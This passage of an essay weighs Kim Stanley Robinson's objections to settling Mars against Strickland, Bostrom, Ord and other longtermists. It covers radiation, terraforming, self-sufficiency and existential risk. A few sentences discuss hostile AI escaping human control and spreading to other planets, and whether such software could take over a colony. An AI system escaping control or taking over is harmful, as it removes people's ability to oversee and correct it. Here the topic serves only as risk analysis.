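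This plan avoids the hardest questions about settlement. Nobody would have children on Mars or spend a lifetime in low gravity, and the base could go on importing whatever it couldn't make. In one respect it is worse than settling, because a visitor makes the crossing twice. With six months of travel each way and 500 days on the surface, the doses that Curiosity measured add up as follows:

(360 days × 1.8) + (500 days × 0.65) = about 970 millisieverts

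That is well over NASA's limit, although shielding would reduce it. A settler who crossed once and then lived underground could receive less. Robinson accepts that his scientists would be "radiated" and might damage their bodies, but he thinks they would have the time of their lives.

Antarctica is also a useful test of the backup argument. It has breathable air, normal gravity and plenty of water, and people have kept bases there for generations, but no base could survive without outside supplies. The comparison is imperfect because governments have agreed not to mine there and nobody has seriously tried to build a self-sufficient town.

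### The case for settling

Strickland, replying directly to the 2018 interview, prefers to compare Mars to Siberia, where people lived tens of thousands of years ago with far less powerful technology than ours. But those people could breathe the air and hunt for food, while on Mars technology would have to supply both air and food.

His hard-drive analogy covers plants and animals, skills, customs and works of art as well as people. He wants to copy them all, and asks, "Are not two copies better than one?" Two are better if the second works without the first. Strickland admits that a single small settlement, permanently underground, "would not be very useful if it stays that way." Robinson had said almost the same thing about small settlements, so the two disagree about whether one could grow.

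They also disagree about landing. Robinson complained to Knych that Mars's atmosphere is too thin to slow a ship down but thick enough to burn it up. The bouncing airbags that protected some early rovers would not work for people, and Starship's landing would kill everyone on board if anything went wrong. Strickland considers the problem "solved in principle," because SpaceX's Falcon 9 boosters fire their engines as they fall back through the thin upper air and then land upright. That is good evidence for the last part of a Martian landing, but a ship from Earth would arrive several times faster than a Falcon booster and would first have to survive the heat. Safety also matters more as the number of flights grows. If one landing in a hundred killed everyone on board, moving a million people would kill 10,000 of them.

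Strickland rightly objects that Robinson talks about billionaires fleeing, when Musk's plan is about ordinary settlers who would work hard to make the settlement succeed. He is less fair when he says that opponents of settlement want all space activity to stop until Earth is perfect. Robinson thinks settlement should wait until civilization on Earth is sustainable, but he wants more space science now.

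For the longer term Strickland proposes to thicken the Martian air with nitrogen and perfluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, until water flows and birds can fly. He doesn't explain where the nitrogen would come from. To give Mars nitrogen at three tenths of Earth's sea-level air pressure, settlers would need:

pressure × surface area ÷ gravity = 30,000 Pa × 1.44 × 10¹⁴ m² ÷ 3.7 m/s² = about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg

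This is nearly a third of all the nitrogen in Earth's atmosphere, and Mars's air holds less than a thousandth of the amount needed. Unless the planet has large undiscovered deposits, settlers would have to bring nitrogen from elsewhere in the solar system. Stranger's Guide reports that Musk has suggested setting off nuclear explosions over the poles. Turning the carbon dioxide ice there into gas would only about double the thickness of an atmosphere that is less than one percent as thick as Earth's.

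*The case for Mars terraforming research*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Astronomy* by Erika DeBenedictis and colleagues, argues that researchers should find out what is physically and biologically possible so that people can later make an informed choice about terraforming. Robinson could accept much of this. He told Knych that robots might terraform Mars around the year 4500, and he judges any space project by whether it helps to create a sustainable civilization on Earth, which research on how to change a planet's climate might do.

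Strickland's other proposal is to live in rotating habitats in orbit, an idea that the physicist Gerard O'Neill published in 1974. This answers Robinson's worry about gravity, because builders could choose how strong to make it. A wheel about 450 meters across that turned twice a minute would give people at the rim their Earth weight. Strickland says Robinson "totally ignores" such habitats, which may be true of the interview but not of Robinson's fiction. In his novel *2312*, as he told Knych, rich people may go off and "make little utopias all around the solar system." Habitats would still need a closed ecology, and if they're better than planets for human bodies, they weaken the case for Mars in particular.

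Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, has concentrated on Mars since the early 1990s. His central idea is that explorers should make what they need from local materials. In his Mars Direct plan, an empty return ship lands first and makes fuel for the journey home, combining carbon dioxide from the air with hydrogen from Earth to produce methane and oxygen. The crew sets out only after the ship has filled its tanks. SpaceX also intends to make methane and oxygen on Mars.

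NASA has tested part of the idea. Between 2021 and 2023, its MOXIE experiment on the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. A person breathes about 840 grams a day, so this would have lasted one person about three and a half hours. The process works, but engineers would have to scale it up enormously. Zubrin's plan is a way to run an expedition more cheaply, but a settlement that can refuel a ship may still depend on Earth for nearly everything else.

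### What a backup would have to make

A self-sufficient settlement could make air, water and fuel more easily than the other things it would need, because Mars has ice and carbon dioxide. Growing food would require a closed ecology larger and longer-lasting than any people have built. The settlers would also have to make metal, glass and plastics to repair their walls, as well as power stations, pumps, medicines and computer chips. Each of these depends on other industries. A pump, for example, needs a motor, the motor needs copper wire and magnets, and someone has to mine and refine the metals.

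A Mars city could make nearly everything it needs and still fail if shipments from Earth stopped. Suppose a million settlers each use a tonne of manufactured goods a year and import only one percent. They would need 10,000 tonnes a year from Earth, or a hundred shiploads at a hundred tonnes per ship. If those imports included the seals for the airlocks, the city wouldn't last long without them.

Stockpiles would help. In this example, a ten-year reserve would weigh 100,000 tonnes and fill a thousand ships. The settlers would then have ten years to learn to make the missing goods, so a city might become a backup before it was fully self-sufficient. However, some medicines would spoil within those ten years, and a million people may be too few to staff every industry a modern society needs. Nobody knows the minimum number, and better robots could lower it.

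A Mars city without births would die out within a lifetime, however good its supplies and factories were, and nobody knows whether a pregnancy would go well in Martian gravity. The company SpaceBorn United wants to try conceiving human embryos in space, but The Space Review warns of "serious medical and ethical issues." Robinson expects his scientists to have their children on Earth, so they wouldn't have this problem, but Musk's plan requires births on Mars. Long before anyone builds a city, researchers could begin to study the problem by breeding mice in a rotating laboratory in orbit.

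Even a working backup would matter only in some catastrophes. After the impact that killed the dinosaurs, Earth still had breathable air and liquid water, and the ancestors of today's birds and mammals survived. People in well-stocked shelters might survive a similar impact, and Earth would still be more habitable than Mars is now. Strickland replies that settlers who had learned to terraform could come back and restore Earth. That would be valuable if everyone on Earth had died, but the disaster would have to spare Mars. An asteroid hitting Earth would spare it, but a third world war might reach Martian towns, which would be as fragile as the ones in *Red Mars*.

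## Longtermism and what the tech industry should work on

A backup on Mars appeals most to people who give great weight to the distant future. In 2024, Robinson dismissed the philosophies that encourage this view, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, as "bad science fiction stories." He told Stranger's Guide that he was offended as a science fiction writer "because science fiction should not be fantasy."

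Robinson called science fiction "the realism of our time" in an interview with D'Alton (2024), *How science fiction can shape the future*. He doesn't mind impossible starships in a novel. He told Nadis (2020), in *Hold the Starships*, that complaining about them would be like complaining that Middle-earth isn't real. But he objects when people take such stories as a guide to what humanity can or should do.

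### What he finds bad about the stories

One of Robinson's complaints is that they leave out biology. In 2016 he told Bloomberg that people who ignore new biological discoveries when they imagine the future "are doing bad science fiction." He was talking about Mars, but he thinks the same of plans to copy human minds into computers. In an interview about *Aurora*, reproduced in e-flux Conversations' *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history*, he said that idea badly misrepresents what scientists already know about brains.

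He also thinks the stories replace religion. For people who no longer believe in heaven, he said in the same interview, "the species going cosmic is the secular replacement for that religious yearning." He told Nadis that people once expected their souls to outlive their bodies, but science has made that hard to believe. Some now hope to survive inside a computer, he said, and others take comfort in the idea that the species will live on among the stars. Robinson admitted that he badly wants a longer life himself and that his theory might be unfair to others.

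The theory may explain why an idea is attractive, but it can't show that the idea is false. It does fit one passage in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), the paper that set out the case for filling the universe with people. Bostrom suggests there that some people now alive might survive to enjoy a settled galaxy and perhaps experience billions of years of life, and that even a 1 percent chance of this could be worth a great deal. But readers would get no such reward under his main argument, because nearly everyone who would benefit is a stranger not yet born.

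Robinson's other complaint is that technologists avoid politics. "The technology that matters is law, and justice," he told Stranger's Guide, and said "the techno crowd" doesn't want to admit it. He was talking about readers who had taken a single technical fix from his climate novel, but the complaint could also apply to Mars.

The remark fits effective altruism badly, because some of the movement's work isn't futuristic. According to the New Republic, MacAskill's first book directed donors to charities with immediate, measurable benefits, such as those that give out mosquito nets in Africa. Robinson's disagreement with effective altruism seems to be about charity. A 2019 profile in the New Statesman reports that he helps his wife at a dinner for homeless people, but doesn't believe in charity and doubts that the people who receive it like it much. The philosopher Alice Crary similarly criticizes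 effective altruists for relieving suffering while leaving in place the institutions that cause it.

### A ministry for people not yet born

Robinson agrees with longtermists that future people matter. The agency in his novel *The Ministry for the Future* exists to represent them and other species. In *Climate of Violence*, a review essay on the novel, Briggle (2022) says that one obstacle to caring about future people is the discount rate. Economists use this rate to count a cost for less the later it falls. At 3 percent a year, a million dollars of damage 200 years from now counts as about $2,700 today. Many longtermists also refuse to discount people's welfare this way.

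Murphy's team persuades the central banks to issue a "carbon coin" for every ton of carbon dioxide that someone removes from the air or decides not to emit. A Saudi prince can earn coins by leaving oil in the ground, and a small farmer can earn them by restoring soil.

The novel also shows how concern for the future can go wrong. After the Indian heat wave, a group called the Children of Kali brings down sixty passenger jets within hours and kills more than 7,000 people. As Briggle explains, they reason that killing thousands now is justified if it prevents the deaths of millions later. Critics fear that longtermists could reason the same way about far larger numbers. Robinson gives the argument to terrorists, and Murphy says she wants to avoid violence, but in the book the attacks help to end air travel as people knew it.

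Robinson's recent practical proposals are gentler. Speaking to Matey (2026), he praised the Pact for the Future, which the United Nations adopted in September 2024, and said people want to create legal safeguards for future generations. At Oxford, long the center of academic longtermism, a group has named itself after his fictional ministry and holds events about three times a year. Uppsala University in Sweden is to have a similar group.

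He also wants engineers to try to slow the ice sliding off West Antarctica. If the ice sheet broke up, he said, the sea could rise about four meters, and "we wouldn't go extinct, but we would be hammered." Some of the fastest ice moves on a layer of water, and Robinson would drill down and pump the water out. The natural precedent is the Kamb Ice Stream, which nearly stopped more than a century ago, probably because the water beneath it drained elsewhere. If pumping works, it would give people time to take carbon dioxide out of the air, which he thinks will take decades or even centuries. He admits that pumping may not be physically possible.

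### Where he and the longtermists differ

Longtermists could accept that last sentence and draw a different conclusion. MacAskill considers warming of 7 to 9.5 degrees Celsius and finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilizational collapse," according to The New Republic, whose reviewer found this complacent. Robinson is more worried about collapse, but he told McKinnon in 2023 that small numbers of people would probably survive even a runaway greenhouse effect. Both therefore expect humanity to survive climate change. Robinson still makes climate the first priority because he thinks a wrecked civilization is bad enough, while a longtermist who thinks civilization would recover will worry more about dangers that could kill everyone.

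They also differ in how far ahead they look. Robinson told McKinnon that the next 30 years are crucial, and his case for protecting the ice depends only on the next few centuries. But he has also made what amounts to a longtermist argument. He told Nadis that the sun will not burn up Earth for five billion years and that until then the species is most likely to survive here, so people who care about survival should work on a sustainable civilization. The brightening sun will probably make Earth too hot for life much sooner, in about one billion years, but his conclusion still holds.

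Expansion into space divides them more deeply. Bostrom supposes that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people at a time

On these figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

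Robinson and Bostrom largely agree on which work should come first. Robinson told McKinnon that terraforming Mars would be worth doing even if it took 10,000 years, but only after people had solved Earth's problems. By Bostrom's reckoning, even a 10,000-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

Bostrom and Robinson disagree about whether humanity would fail by never leaving Earth. Bostrom thinks staying for good could be an existential catastrophe, because even a peaceful civilization on Earth would use only one star out of ten trillion. Robinson told Nadis that it is wrong to think people have failed if they don't reach the stars. The dispute is partly about values, which no evidence could settle. But if Robinson is right that starships can't work, humanity loses nothing by staying, because it could never have reached the stars.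 Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives would then no longer apply, though his later estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth alone still would.

Longtermists treat the question of who should decide as more political than Robinson suggests. *Space governance* (Moorhouse, 2022), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped found, calls for arms control in space, a fair distribution of its resources and care not to lock in decisions too early. However, The New Republic also quotes a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, an influential longtermist, who found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that rich countries produce more of the innovation on which the far future depends. Robinson's demand for justice is a strong reply to this argument.

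### How much safety another planet would buy

Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded effective altruism with MacAskill, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that settling other planets would not be enough to keep humanity safe, because many dangers would not strike each planet independently. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes a passage in which he writes that war, disease and tyranny can spread between planets, and that hostile artificial intelligence would probably reach them all. If disasters were independent, more planets would bring great safety. With three planets and a 10 percent chance of losing any one of them, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1 percent.

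Ord roughly estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, but the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at only one in 10,000. Settling Mars would help most with the natural risks. *Security Among The Stars*, a longer study of the question, gives supervolcanoes as an example of a risk that settlement would reduce immediately.

Ord puts the risk from artificial intelligence at one in ten, the largest on his list. Robinson said in the *Aurora* interview that "there will be no Singularity," meaning no moment when machines escape human control, and that computers would remain tools. AI has advanced so far since then that his forecast is a poor reason to dismiss the danger.

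*Space settlement and the time of perils* defends settlement against Ord, arguing that hostile software can't take over another world just by being sent there, because something there must also receive it. That may be true of a cautious colony with its own computers, but the argument is less reassuring for a colony that depends on regular software updates from Earth.

Some longtermists also rely on space settlement to justify their focus on reducing existential risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that high estimates of this risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century carries the same one-in-six risk, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century would add only one. The expected number of future lives saved is vast only if the risk later falls to almost nothing, which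 some people expect partly because of space settlement. Thorstad doubts that settling Mars could reduce the risk nearly enough.

An example with invented figures shows what is at stake. Suppose there is a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth, that Mars would escape 20 percent of such catastrophes, and that a Martian city has a 5 percent chance of becoming self-sufficient in time. The city would then reduce the risk of extinction by:

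10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1 percentage point

If the plan also made people careless and raised the risk on Earth by a hundredth, from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, the added risk would cancel the gain. The size of the future makes no difference, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. This is Robinson's moral hazard argument in longtermist terms, and a longtermist could not answer it by pointing to trillions of future lives.

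The same figures can support Musk. If his city left the risk on Earth unchanged, a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of 10¹⁶ future lives would be worth ten trillion lives. So longtermists can't reject Mars just because the gain is small. They have to ask whether the same money would buy more safety elsewhere.

A post on the practical ethics blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre notes that refuges on Earth would protect people from some of the same threats as a Mars settlement, at a small fraction of the cost. Slate Star Codex's *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) also treats sealed refuges on Earth as an alternative to colonies, with a few thousand survivors preserving knowledge until they can rebuild. In 2026, 80,000 Hours listed engineered pandemics, war between great powers, extreme concentration of power and climate change among its top problems. It put space governance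 in a second group and did not include settling Mars in either.

### Philosophers and billionaires

Musk endorsed MacAskill's book, but Musk's projects don't closely follow it. According to The New Republic, MacAskill's suggestions include work on biodefense, cheap tests for new diseases, better protective equipment and donations to clean energy groups. All of that happens on Earth, and Robinson could support most of it. His complaint about biology hardly applies to it.

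Robinson's complaint about politics fits Musk better than it fits the philosophers. Musk has already said he expects Mars to be a direct democracy with no law longer than *The Lord of the Rings*. Robinson also expects some direct democracy there, but he doesn't think the owner of the rockets should decide how Mars is governed. The complaint partly applies to the philosophers too, because they rely on rich donors. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a Facebook cofounder, gave MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism $7.5 million for research on the long-run future.

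### Taxes, budgets and private fortunes

Robinson would rather there were no billionaires. In 2018 he told Martindale that he favored progressive taxes on income and capital, as the economist Thomas Piketty has proposed, so that the richest people "max out at a certain nicely high number." He suggested that taxpayers might choose which government programs received part of their money. In 2026 he told Matey that everyone should have enough for a decent life and that the richest should have ten times that, with progressive taxation above it. If $1 million counted as enough, nobody would keep much more than $10 million.

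He also gave Martindale annual budgets for four American science agencies:

- NASA: $100 billion, up from about $20 billion
- National Science Foundation: $200 billion, up from about $7 billion
- National Institutes of Health: $200 billion
- Department of Energy: $100 billion

NASA's share would come from the Pentagon, since many of the same companies supply both. Sending people to Mars was a low priority for Robinson. Even after a fivefold increase, NASA would get only a sixth of the total, and he wanted space science to receive money in proportion to its usefulness on Earth. His example was the ozone hole, which he said people had stopped by studying the atmospheres of Venus and Mars. That overstates the role of planetary science, because although research on Venus helped chemists understand chlorine, British scientists found the hole with ground instruments in Antarctica.

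Strickland defends the billionaires, arguing that governments are "mired down" and somebody has to be the "point man" for work they will never do. SpaceX's cheap launches are good evidence that a private company can move faster than NASA. But the company was close to bankruptcy in 2008 when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo. Musk also wasn't yet a billionaire when he founded it in 2002. He had less than $200 million. Robinson's 2018 tax might have let him keep that much, but a ten-to-one cap would not have.

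Strickland also hopes that space development will protect Earth from asteroids. The US government has already begun this work. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft, which had launched on a SpaceX rocket, into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit. Robinson would prefer a similar arrangement. He told Nadis that NASA has always paid private companies to build its equipment, although he would like a publicly owned builder instead.

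In Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, the economist Noah Smith answers the novelist Charles Stross and the scholar Tyler Austin Harper, who blame the genre for giving billionaires bad ideas. Smith says that the idea of Mars colonies comes from hopeful books, including Robinson's trilogy, and that science fiction is so varied that readers probably pick authors who share their politics. He adds that the genre may have inspired some of the engineers who improved solar panels and batteries. The writer Adam Becker views its influence less favorably. According to Programmable Mutter's *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, he argues that Silicon Valley took its vision of the future from the space stories of the 1950s and 1960s.

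Robinson agrees with part of each view. He thinks stories influence people, and he wants more good ones, such as stories about health for all. Smith says most science fiction fans regard spreading life through space as "a sign of a civilization that made it." Robinson told Nadis almost the same thing about terraforming Mars, but he expects the civilization to succeed on Earth first.

Robinson has criticized the kind of start-up that his own fiction influenced. Luke Iseman founded Make Sunsets after reading *The Ministry for the Future* and Neal Stephenson's *Termination Shock*, Stranger's Guide reports. He and his partner, Andrew Song, release balloons of sulfur dioxide over Nevada to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Mexico banned solar geoengineering after the company released a balloon there without permission. When McKinnon described a start-up of this kind in 2023, Robinson called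 it "simply a scam," because it was sending up grams of sulfur dioxide when cooling the planet would take millions of tons. He said the hard question was who should decide and how they would persuade everyone else.

That is a fair answer to Iseman, but in the novel India sprays the stratosphere without waiting for other countries to agree. Robinson can say, as he did about Musk, that he isn't responsible for what readers do with his books, and MacAskill could say the same about Musk.

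Opponents of geoengineering also warn of moral hazard, the risk that people who can cool the planet artificially will go on burning fossil fuels. Robinson told McKinnon that this was a false problem, and told Matey, "What was a moral hazard in the 1990s is now a practical necessity." Yet he makes the same kind of argument against colonizing Mars. He could reply that cooling the planet might save millions of lives in a heat wave, while a city on Mars would save nobody on Earth. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it means that moral hazard alone is not a sufficient argument against colonizing Mars.
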